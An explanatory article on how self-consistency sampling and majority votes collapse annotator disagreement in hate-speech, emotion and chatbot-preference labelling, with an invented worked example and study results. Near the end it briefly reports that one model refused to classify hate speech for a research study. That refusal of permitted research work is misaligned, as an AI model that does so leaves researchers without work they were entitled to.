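# How self-consistency sampling can erase annotator disagreement when language models produce majority labels

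## Why annotators disagree, and what self-consistency was designed to do

Annotators disagree when they give the same item different labels, such as when one finds a comment hateful and another finds it merely rude. In self-consistency, a program asks a language model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. Researchers devised the method for arithmetic and other problems with one right answer. Developers now also use it to label text, including text that people disagree about, and the final label doesn't show that disagreement.

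Researchers reduce human labels in a similar way. To build a dataset for detecting hate speech, they collect posts, write instructions called guidelines, and pay several annotators to put each post in a category. They usually keep only the category that most annotators chose, called the majority label. This is a hard label, meaning a single category. A soft label records the share of judgements in each category, such as 67% hateful and 33% not. With hard labels, a post that two of three annotators called hateful is recorded the same way as a post that all three called hateful.

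Annotators often disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect judge whether each was sexist. The three split on 34.1% of the comments. Inattention is a poor explanation, because the researchers hid 450 clear-cut comments among the rest and every annotator got at least 95.3% of them right. As Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge, the hidden comments were easy, so these scores show that the annotators were paying attention but reveal little about where each would draw the line. One Moroccan annotator called 33.2% of the comments sexist, while another called 55.3% of the same comments sexist.

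### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

People give different labels for at least three reasons, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates using a model from survey research. The simplest is carelessness. Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth might still mark the claim true in one session and false in the next because they are tired or distracted. The second is ambiguity, which more care does not remove. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. Guidelines can be ambiguous too, for instance when they tell annotators to flag hate speech without mentioning insults to politicians. The third is a difference in values. One person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another does not, and both would give the same answer next month.

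Chew and colleagues write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here μ is the shared reading of the item, and δ is the annotator's stable departure from it. The other terms are the item's difficulty (β), the annotator's general habits, such as strictness (ρ), and momentary slips (σ). If δ is zero for everyone, the item has one true label, and a majority vote is a sensible way to cancel individual slips, though it cannot correct an ambiguity that misleads everybody. If δ is not zero, the disagreement will remain however carefully the annotators work.

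Detailed guidelines can suppress much of the disagreement among annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. Average agreement was 73.9% in the group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines, and 72.5% in a control group given only a short definition of hate speech. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.20 in the personal group and 0.78 in the guidelines group, where 1 is perfect agreement. People in the guidelines group mostly applied the stated rule in place of their own view, as instructed, and there is no reason to think that the guidelines changed their minds about what is hateful.

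### Valid differences and plain mistakes

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that arise when annotators give their best judgement and more than one label is defensible. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. On her account, a single true label makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. Developers train models towards the single label and then score them against it, so a model that reproduces a reasonable minority reading is penalised in both training and evaluation.

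Natural language inference is a harder case for this argument than toxicity, because it looks like logic, whereas few people expect agreement about insults. An annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), 48 native English speakers labeled 122 such pairs, with at least ten responses to each, and explained every label they chose.

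In one pair, the premise is that the Civic Museum exhibits a set of river gods in wax, the original models. The hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. Earlier annotators had unanimously chosen neutral. Some of the new annotators agreed, because the premise mentions no visitors, but others chose entailment, because many people go to museums. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), an earlier version of the same study, reports an average of 73% neutral, 23% entailment and 4% contradiction. Annotators could pick several labels if they felt unsure, but in 83% of responses they picked only one, so most of the variation came from differences between people who were each fairly sure of their answer. The researchers had chosen 110 of the 122 pairs because annotators were already known to disagree on them, so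 the study shows that valid differences exist but doesn't measure how common they are. It also found six responses in which the annotator had misread the sentences.

The opposing view rests mainly on misreadings of that kind, which are not always rare. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label and explain 500 inference pairs. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each anonymized explanation made sense for its label. After this second round, 188 pairs (37.6%) had at least one label that none of its original annotators still supported. For example, one premise put the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator accepted the hypothesis that they can cost as much as $5, then rejected that label on review. Treating every minority label as a perspective preserves mistakes like this one.

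Removing the rejected labels still did not produce consensus, as the pairs kept 1.5 different labels on average, down from about 1.8. When Chew and colleagues analysed the same data, they concluded that stable differences between annotators explained more of the disagreement than a single shared truth would allow. With four annotators and one task, that is suggestive at most, and they point out that stable differences can also come from a shared shortcut or unequal expertise. The share of disagreement caused by error surely varies by task. For labels recording which of two chatbot answers people prefer, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) estimates that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. Nobody can work out that share from the votes, because a two-to-one split looks the same whether the third person made a mistake or meant their answer.

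### What a majority vote does to the minority

A dissenting label can be deliberate. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) note in *Dealing with Disagreements* that annotators from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets draw on their own experience and label those tweets differently from graduate students. Such people are scarce on crowd-work platforms, so a majority vote will usually go against them. Majority labels can also contradict one another. If two posts contain the same phrase, and most of the first post's annotators find it offensive while most of the second's do not, the dataset will record the phrase as hateful in one post and harmless in the other, even though every annotator was consistent.

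Davani and colleagues measure the disagreement on an item with yes-or-no labels as

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{n_{\text{yes}} \times n_{\text{no}}}{(n_{\text{yes}} + n_{\text{no}})^2}$$

which is 0 for a unanimous item, about 0.22 for a two-to-one split and 0.25 for an even one. A dataset that holds only majority labels has nothing left from which to compute it. To see what the individual labels were worth, the researchers trained a model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with a separate output for each of 18 annotators, and took a majority of the outputs only at the end. It predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels (59.5 against 57.3 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines false alarms and misses). Its uncertainty also followed the annotators' real disagreement more closely. On emotion labels the accuracy result was mixed, and the ordinary model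 did better on four of six emotions in the full dataset. The advantage in tracking disagreement held for nearly all of them, and it is the better argument for keeping individual labels.

Majority labels reflect some annotators' judgments less well than others'. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label, again correcting for chance. For the emotion of disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset, white annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a gap that was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group. The researchers found no significant difference by gender or politics, and they note that some annotators with low scores may simply have labelled badly. Even keeping every label would not make a dataset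 representative. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the spread of beliefs about a single item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators from the relevant population.

Some projects should not preserve the spread of labels. A social media company has to apply one content policy to everybody, and Röttger and colleagues argue that its dataset should encode that policy. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work, and a majority label is reasonable. They call this prescriptive labelling and contrast it with descriptive labelling, which surveys what people believe. They criticize datasets whose makers never decided which of the two they were building.

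### Sampling many answers and keeping one

Self-consistency comes from work on questions that have an answer key, which makes that decision easy. A language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, and temperature controls how varied this sampling is. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, set out the method in three steps:

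1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes a chain of thought before answering.
2. Sample many outputs for the same question, instead of taking the likeliest next word every time. Wang and colleagues drew 40, at a temperature of 0.7 for their largest model.
3. Extract the final answer from each output, set the reasoning aside, and keep the most frequent answer.

With *m* outputs and extracted answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the chosen answer is

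$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 when an output gave answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for *a*. Dividing this count by *m* gives the vote share, the fraction of samples that gave that answer. The formula returns only the winning answer, not its share. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the output. With suitable scaling for length, the weighting made almost no difference, because the model assigned about the same probability to its outputs whether they were right or wrong.

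Self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% with a single chain of thought to 74.4%. The model and that score are now outdated, but the method is still used, partly because it needs no extra training or human labels. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the plain majority vote as the baseline for newer techniques.

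Self-consistency relies on a hypothesis from Wang and colleagues that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, converge on one answer while mistakes scatter over many. In one of their sample problems, about a woman who sells her leftover eggs, two different calculations arrive at $18, and two faulty calculations are unlikely to give the same wrong sum. If mistakes are scattered enough, the correct answer can win the vote even when the model gives it only 30% of the time, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. If the mistakes concentrate on one answer, the vote can fail. A proof in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that, as samples accumulate, a correct answer loses to any wrong answer that the model is more likely to give.

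A model's wrong answers sometimes agree with each other, even in mathematics. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, and estimated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. It was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, and rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made errors rarer, which roughly offset the harm to voting overall. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, even though average accuracy rose slightly for both.

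### Why a contested label need not fit

Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions whose answer comes from a fixed set. "Hateful" and "not hateful" form a fixed set, so a developer can apply the method to hate speech, but the reasoning behind it transfers much less well. With only two labels, mistakes cannot scatter across different wrong answers, because every wrong output gives the same label. More seriously, sound reasoning can lead to different labels. A model labeling the museum pair might generate the argument that the premise mentions no visitors in some samples, and that museums draw crowds in others. Annotators gave both arguments and stood by them. The vote keeps the more frequent conclusion and discards the other as it would an arithmetic error.

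Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency with the remark that "people think differently". They meant that people can take different routes to the same answer, and they sampled many routes to find that answer. Annotators who disagree about a joke or an insult, however, often disagree about the answer itself.

The samples are repeated draws from one model rather than answers from different people, and the model's training affects how varied they are. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Neither method, in its usual form, encourages a model to split its answers in the same proportions as people do. Only a comparison with human labels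 can show whether a 70% vote for "hateful" resembles the share of annotators who would choose that label.

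## A worked example: one post, ten people and repeated model answers

The post, annotators and figures in this example are invented. Ten annotators judge whether this post is hateful: "Another busload of them at the lake today. So much for a quiet summer." Six think "them" means the asylum seekers housed nearby and label the post hateful. The other four read it as a grumble about day-trippers and label it not hateful.

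The share of annotators who chose "hateful", *p*, is 0.6. Davani and colleagues measure disagreement as *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

A developer now replaces the ten people with a language model, samples it eleven times and records only the most frequent label, "hateful", in the dataset. The split among the ten people can disappear at three points: the question the developer asks the model, the sampling of its answers, and the vote that reduces those answers to one label.

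### A question with one right answer

A small change in a prompt's wording is enough to remove the annotators' split from the model's answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote two prompts for the same hate-speech posts. In one, they ask for the percentage of annotators who would call the post hate speech, and the model replies with a number such as 0.3. In the other, they ask for "the label most likely assigned by human annotators", and the model replies with 1 or 0. Both prompts include an instruction to consider that people may read the post differently.

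For the lake post, the right answer is 0.6 to the percentage prompt and 1 to the prompt for the majority label. A model that predicted all ten annotators' votes correctly would therefore answer 1 every time, and its vote share for "hateful" would be 100%. It would give the same eleven answers for a post that nine of the ten annotators called hateful. Any 0 among the samples would be a mistake about which label was more common.

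Real models do make such mistakes, probably more often when the human vote is close. A vote share collected with this prompt can therefore still hint at disagreement, but because that signal comes from the model's errors, it should fade as models get better at predicting the majority label.

Ni and colleagues use an item with a 60/40 split to separate this problem from calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model predicts the majority label for that item with 100% confidence, its calibration error is zero, because the majority label counts as correct. But if someone reads the 100% as a forecast of how people divide, they will conclude that nobody disagreed. A developer who checks only calibration will not notice this error.

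Asking "Is this post hateful?" doesn't solve the problem, because the question doesn't specify whose judgement the model should give, and if the model can only output 1 or 0, no single output can express a 60/40 split. This may be the right question for a company that applies one written policy. A developer who wants to know what share of people would choose each label has to ask for that, or at least ask the model to answer as one annotator among many, so that both labels are acceptable.

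### One respondent asked eleven times

Suppose the developer does ask the model to answer as one annotator, and it returns "hateful" in about 60% of samples. The numbers now match the human ones, but they measure something else. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, shows the difference. Let *Y* be 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful", and let *A* be the respondent who gives the label. Then

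$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid A)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A]\big)$$

The first term, the within-person part, is how much each respondent's answers would vary if someone asked them the same question repeatedly, averaged over respondents. The second, the between-person part, is how far apart the respondents' usual answers are. The two terms can add up to the same total for very different groups.

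| Who labels the lake post (illustrative) | Within-person part | Between-person part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people who always answer "hateful" and four who never do | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Six people who answer "hateful" 90% of the time and four who do so 15% of the time | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.24 |
| Ten people who each answer "hateful" 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| One model that answers "hateful" 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

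The between-person part of the model's variance is zero because there is only one respondent, so all of the variance comes from differences among its repeated answers. Wang and colleagues called their method a "self-ensemble", in contrast to the usual ensemble of several separately trained models.

Human annotations vary both within and between people. Chew and colleagues give the example of "Oh, that's just perfect", which might be sincere or sarcastic. Without context, the same annotator might call it offensive in one session and not in the next. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a real case of variation between people. Six annotators labelled TikTok content for hostility to immigrants, first in a pilot and then in the main round. One applied the anti-immigrant label to 34–37% of items across the two phases, while the others applied it to 16–29%. Random slips would be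 unlikely to give the same person the highest rate both times.

Even a person's inconsistency may not resemble a model's. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared an expert reader with three families of language models. All of them divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, and the expert repeated the work months later. In all three myths, the expert placed the boundaries in much the same places each time but labelled the segments differently. The models showed no such consistent pattern. One reader and three texts can't establish how people in general vary, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's resampled answers as a stand-in for a person's repeated answers.

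If the total is right, the source of the variance doesn't matter to someone who needs only the percentage. A model that returned "hateful" 60% of the time would supply a good soft label for the lake post. But a model can give the same label nearly every time to a post that people disagree about.

In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) found that a model's repeated answers varied less than people's ratings. They wrote 60 sentences about people's abilities, half containing "even" and half "only", and asked 108 people to rate how able the person in each sentence was, from 1 to 5. They then ran Llama 3.3 70B on every sentence 20 times under each of four layouts of the rating scale, which gave 4,800 answers. For the "only" sentences, people averaged 4.31, while the model answered 5 every time. The model also varied much less than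 people did on the "even" sentences, and changing the temperature made little difference on the items they retested. Brousse and Radpour conclude that repeated runs show noise around one fixed judgement, whereas differences among people reflect different interpretations. They tested only one model on one kind of sentence, but that is enough to show that repeated sampling doesn't guarantee a human-like spread.

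More samples cannot fix this, because they only improve the estimate of the model's own probability of answering "hateful" and add no information about the ten annotators. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares a model's repeated attempts at one problem to members of one household answering a survey. The paper addresses how well those attempts measure accuracy on a whole benchmark, but the comparison also applies to the lake post.

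A developer could try to create the missing respondents by describing ten different people to the model and asking it to answer as each of them. Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested this idea in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini personas based on the attributes of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with each person's own answers.

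Personas made the models' answers differ, but the answers depended too heavily on the personas' attributes. Those attributes explained 19.2% of the variance in real people's answers, but they produced variance equal to 61.7% of the human total for Gemini and 46.8% for GPT-5-mini. Most human variation was among people with similar attributes, and the models reproduced little of it. Running the same persona again added variance equal to only 12% of the human variance that the attributes left unexplained. The correlation between a model's answers and those of the person it was imitating was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

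Some of the unexplained human variation is surely inconsistency within each person, since the survey recorded each answer only once. Answering attitude questions also differs from labeling hate speech. Still, the result suggests that ten personas would give the lake post ten typical answers, with much less variety than real people who fit each description. Using ten different models could also add respondents, but models tend to share errors.

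### What the vote removes

The vote destroys the split even when the sampler is perfect. Assume that each sample independently returns "hateful" with probability *p*, and that the number of samples *n* is odd, so there are no ties. The probability that the final label is "hateful" is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of samples that return "hateful", and the binomial coefficient counts the different orders in which *k* such answers can occur among *n*. The sum covers every result in which "hateful" has a majority. For 11 samples and *p* = 0.6, these are the results with 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 "hateful" answers:

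$$P_{11} \approx 0.221 + 0.236 + 0.177 + 0.089 + 0.027 + 0.004 \approx 0.75$$

The same calculation for other sample sizes gives the following results. The last column applies the procedure to 1,000 posts that all divide people 60/40.

| Samples per post | Chance that the final label is "hateful" | Expected "not hateful" labels among 1,000 such posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 400 |
| 11 | 75% | 247 |
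| 41 | 90% | 97 |
| 101 | 98% | 21 |

The sampler is equally faithful in every row, and only the number of votes changes. The more samples the developer draws, the less often the minority reading reaches the dataset.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) use almost the same calculation in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* to explain why voting is useful. In their example, a model choosing between two possible answers picks the correct one 60% of the time, and a majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. Fewer than ten samples would be enough if correct answers counted twice as much as incorrect ones, so they propose weighting each vote by the model's own confidence rating. This is clearly an improvement for an arithmetic problem, but if the model gave its "hateful" answers to the lake post higher ratings, the same weighting would remove the four annotators'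 reading with fewer samples.

The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the 40% are wrong. The classic argument that larger juries make better decisions also assumes that one verdict is correct. Without that assumption, adding votes only makes the more common answer more likely to win.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" for this reason, the mode being the most common answer. The size of that answer's lead affects only how many samples voting needs to select it reliably. If the sampler returned "hateful" 52% of the time, a vote over 101 samples would choose that label about 66% of the time, and a vote over 1,001 samples about 90% of the time. With enough samples, an almost even split would look nearly as settled as a clear majority.

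These figures depend on the samples being independent, which is a reasonable approximation for one model and one fixed prompt. Bay and Yearick checked this using a small Llama model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each problem in each of five sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%, so a majority vote would discard a correct answer on 43% of the problems.

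### Saving the counts

The obvious remedy is to store the vote share along with the label, which takes almost no extra effort. If the sampler does match people, this works, and extra samples now help. The share is typically off from 60% by about 15 percentage points with 11 samples, and by about 5 points with 101.

But suppose the model returns "hateful" with probability 0.95 for the lake post. Its usual answer matches the majority label, but its answers are far less divided than the annotators' were. The chance that all 11 samples agree is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%, and another 33% of runs have exactly one dissenting sample. The closest that 11 samples can come to a 60/40 split is seven votes to four, and fewer than two runs in a thousand would have seven or fewer "hateful" answers. Taking 101 samples would estimate the model's 95% more precisely but bring the developer no closer to the annotators'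 60%.

A developer with human labels for some posts might use them to correct the shares, for instance by learning that a 95% share from this model usually corresponds to 60% among people. That could help on average, but it fails where the samples are unanimous. A post that divides people 60/40 and a post that everyone finds hateful can both get 11 votes out of 11, and no later correction to the shares can distinguish them.

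Storing vote shares therefore recovers only the disagreement that the majority vote discards. It can't recover a split the sampler never produced, or one the model was prompted to ignore. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, real models' vote shares usually matched the human split less closely than percentages the models gave directly.

### A thousand posts and the same four dissenters

Suppose the ten annotators label 1,000 posts like this one and split six to four on each. They produce 6,000 "hateful" judgements and 4,000 "not hateful" ones. A majority vote among them labels all 1,000 posts hateful, and a vote over 101 samples from a perfectly matched model labels about 979 of them hateful. Either way, the "not hateful" judgements, 40% of the total, almost disappear. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that a majority vote moves the estimated population average further from the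 true one because it does not discard ratings at random. Here the average rises from 60% "hateful" to 100% with the annotators' vote and about 98% with the model's.

Taking one sample per post would keep the overall rate near 60%. But about 400 posts would receive the "not hateful" label at random, even though they were no less hateful than the rest. Such labels might be acceptable for estimating how common hateful posts are, but they would be useless for deciding what to do about any one post.

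It also matters whether the same people dissent each time. If the minority changes from post to post, each annotator might dissent on 400 posts and agree with the majority on 600, so the final labels reflect everyone equally, though imperfectly. If the same four people always dissent, perhaps because they live in lakeside towns where residents talk about tourists this way, the final labels match the other six on all 1,000 posts and these four on none. A classifier trained on those labels would learn that such remarks are always hateful.

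The harm can run in the other direction. Suppose six annotators find the posts harmless, and the four who find them hateful are asylum seekers, the group the posts are about. The dataset would then label 1,000 posts harmless, even though those four would have objected to every one.

Quality control can make this worse. In their study of sexism detection, *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) point out that dataset builders usually remove unreliable annotators before combining the remaining labels, and that both steps may silence equally valid minority opinions. In the lake example, a filter based on agreement with the majority would give the four dissenters the lowest possible score and might exclude them before the vote.

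A fairer check is to ask the same annotator about the same post again. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this and calls it a self-consistency check, though it doesn't involve sampling a model. People can reasonably disagree with each other on a subjective task, but each person's answers should mostly stay the same when the question is repeated. The four lakeside annotators would pass this check, and someone clicking at random would fail it.

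Soft labels don't reveal the pattern either. Whether the dissenters rotate or stay the same, every post has a 60/40 split and a variance of 0.24. Only the individual labels differ. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which builders release their data, and each would show something different here:

- With only the combined label, all 1,000 posts are simply hateful.
- With the share of annotators who chose each label, every post is visibly contested, but nobody can see that the same people keep losing.
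- With anonymous individual labels, the four consistent dissenters become visible.
- With individual labels and background information, a reader could also learn that the four come from lakeside towns.

Prabhakaran and colleagues urge dataset builders to release each annotator's labels, and to add background information about annotators where they can do so responsibly, though they acknowledge that this information is tricky to share. A pipeline that samples one model can supply a combined label and a vote share, but it can't supply annotators' individual labels or backgrounds because its samples don't come from individual annotators.

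The main advantage of a vote among ten people over a vote among eleven model samples is that it starts with labels from ten different people, which the builder can keep. Someone can later recount them, collect more, or look for annotators who always dissent. The human vote still turns a split of six against four into "hateful", and ten people is a small group. If 60% of a population would call the lake post hateful, ten people drawn at random would produce a "hateful" majority only 63% of the time, a tie 20% of the time and the opposite majority 17% of the time.

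A developer can keep a model's eleven outputs too, and their reasoning may be worth reading, since one of them might mention day-trippers, but all eleven still come from one respondent. With people, the developer can ask the four who dissented what they meant, and find out whether they misread the post or would give the same answer again. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did something similar when they had annotators review their own labels.

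## Hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences: sampled votes against stated percentages

Ni and colleagues, whose two prompts appeared in the lake example, also measured how closely real models' vote shares match the splits among real annotators. They write that developers who use self-consistency to get better majority labels need extra caution because "the sampling-based approach may overlook disagreements". They first posted the paper in June 2025 as *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* and published it in March 2026 under its present title, which asks about reasoning.

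The study compares two estimates of how annotators would divide. A sampled distribution is the vote shares from a model's repeated answers. A stated distribution, which the paper calls a verbalized distribution, is the percentage a model writes when asked for one. Stated percentages came much closer to the human splits. This is strong evidence against one common way of labelling data, but weaker evidence against sampling in general, because the model is asked a different question for each estimate.

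### The tasks and the models

The items come from three datasets. In the Gab Hate Corpus, annotators decided whether a social media post was hate speech. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", and Ni and colleagues turned it into three yes-or-no tasks, one each for whether a comment expresses a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. In HelpSteer2, annotators chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers.

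*Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* reports at least three annotators for each post. Ni and colleagues kept only items with four or more, because when one of three annotators disagrees, that person may have clicked the wrong button. This left 3,330 Gab posts, 20,014 Reddit comments and 2,467 pairs of chatbot answers.

For the Reddit comments, the rule that removed items with few labels also selected for disagreement. According to *GoEmotions* (2020), three raters labelled every comment, and two more were added only if no two of the first three had chosen the same emotion. The emotion tasks therefore consist of comments on which the first three raters disagreed, although that disagreement can disappear when emotions are grouped, since joy, love and pride all count as "positive".

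The researchers drew two test sets from each task. "Random" has 1,000 items chosen at random from those that passed the filter. "HighVar" (high variance) has 200 items on which at least two annotators dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

They tested five pairs of models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). One model in each pair represented RLHF training, such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or DeepSeek-V3. The other represented RLVR training and was either DeepSeek-R1 or a smaller model derived from it. The RLHF models answered both with and without a chain of thought, while the RLVR models always reasoned at length before answering.

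Each model answered every item ten times to produce the sampled distribution, at temperature 0.7 for RLHF models and 0.6 for RLVR models. It gave a single percentage for the stated distribution. RLHF models did this at temperature 0, which removes nearly all random variation. Every prompt included the original dataset's guidelines, and half of the settings added five example items with the human percentages filled in.

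### Measuring closeness to people

Let $p_d$ be the share of annotators who gave item *d* the positive label, such as "hateful", and let $\hat{p}_d$ be the model's estimate of that share. Ni and colleagues used two measures of how well the estimates fit.

$$\text{VarCorr} = \text{Corr}\big(p_d(1-p_d),\ \hat{p}_d(1-\hat{p}_d)\big)$$

$$\text{DistAlign} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |p_d - \hat{p}_d|$$

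VarCorr is the correlation, across all items, between the annotators' disagreement and the model's predicted disagreement. A high score means the model tends to predict more disagreement on items where annotators disagree more. DistAlign is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, so lower is better.

In this invented example, 100%, 80% and 60% of annotators call three posts hateful:

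| Predicted shares for the three posts | VarCorr | DistAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 60% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 100%, 100%, 90% | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | undefined | 0.30 |

The predictions in the second row are close to unanimous for every post, yet VarCorr is 0.76 because the one post with any predicted disagreement is also the one that divides people most. VarCorr doesn't measure how large the predicted disagreement is. DistAlign reflects its size but can't show whether a model has identified the posts that divide people. VarCorr is undefined for the constant guess in the last row because its predicted disagreement is the same for every post.

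Ni and colleagues also computed F1 for the majority label, here on a scale from 0 to 1. They left F1 and VarCorr out of the HighVar tests, where the majority is narrow and annotators disagree heavily on every item.

### Results in 120 settings

The comparison of sampled votes with stated percentages covers 120 settings, which combine four model sizes, three reasoning setups, five tasks, and prompts with or without examples. It excludes the 671-billion-parameter models because sampling them ten times per item cost too much. On Random items, stated percentages did better on VarCorr in 95.0% of settings and on DistAlign in 92.5%. On HighVar items, they had the lower DistAlign in 98.3% of settings. Sampled votes were usually better at predicting the majority label, with stated percentages having the higher F1 in only 28.3% of settings.

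The scores for Llama-3.3-70B, without chain of thought or examples, show roughly how much the two methods differ. Each cell gives the score for the stated distribution first, then the score for the sampled one.

| Task | VarCorr, Random | DistAlign, Random | F1, Random | DistAlign, HighVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.337 / 0.074 | 0.238 / 0.263 | 0.274 / 0.298 | 0.262 / 0.478 |
| Positive emotion | 0.241 / 0.006 | 0.221 / 0.291 | 0.620 / 0.644 | 0.307 / 0.446 |
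| Negative emotion | 0.409 / 0.043 | 0.245 / 0.367 | 0.579 / 0.565 | 0.277 / 0.495 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.126 / 0.014 | 0.258 / 0.393 | 0.487 / 0.513 | 0.225 / 0.451 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.171 / 0.024 | 0.263 / 0.412 | 0.717 / 0.673 | 0.294 / 0.467 |

The sampled votes gave almost no indication of which items people disagree about, with VarCorr between 0.006 and 0.074. The stated percentages gave some indication, most of all for negative emotions, but the correlation there was still modest at 0.409.

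The HighVar errors are too large to be explained by drawing only ten samples. If a model answered "yes" 60% of the time for a comment that divides people 60/40, ten samples would miss the human share by about 0.12 on average. Llama missed by 0.446 to 0.495. On a 60/40 split, a unanimous vote misses by 0.4 if it agrees with the majority and by 0.6 if it doesn't, so the emotion scores are about what a model would get by repeating one answer and often choosing the minority's label. If half of its positive-emotion votes favored the minority's label, a score of 0.446 would mean that only about one sampled answer in 20 differed from the model's own majority answer.

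This loss happened before any majority vote. Ni and colleagues scored the shares of sampled answers directly, so a developer who saved every count would have had the same numbers.

The clearest exception is the 8-billion-parameter RLHF model on the hate corpus. Without chain of thought or examples, its sampled votes beat its stated percentages on all three Random measures: 0.357 against 0.283 on VarCorr, 0.158 against 0.290 on DistAlign (where lower is better), and 0.398 against 0.225 on F1. On HighVar posts, the two methods scored about the same (0.333 for sampling, 0.317 for stated percentages). Sampling had the lower DistAlign on Random items in nine of the 120 settings, and seven of those nine used an 8-billion-parameter model.

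The same small model also had more divided votes. Without chain of thought or examples, its sampled HighVar scores ranged from 0.240 to 0.408, while the three larger models scored between 0.429 and 0.495. Its F1 scores were about as good as the 70-billion-parameter model's, so the extra variety didn't reduce its accuracy on the majority label. It is hard to know whether size was responsible, because Meta's own 8-billion-parameter model refused to classify hate speech and Ni and colleagues replaced it with Tulu 3.1, which another developer trained from the same base model.

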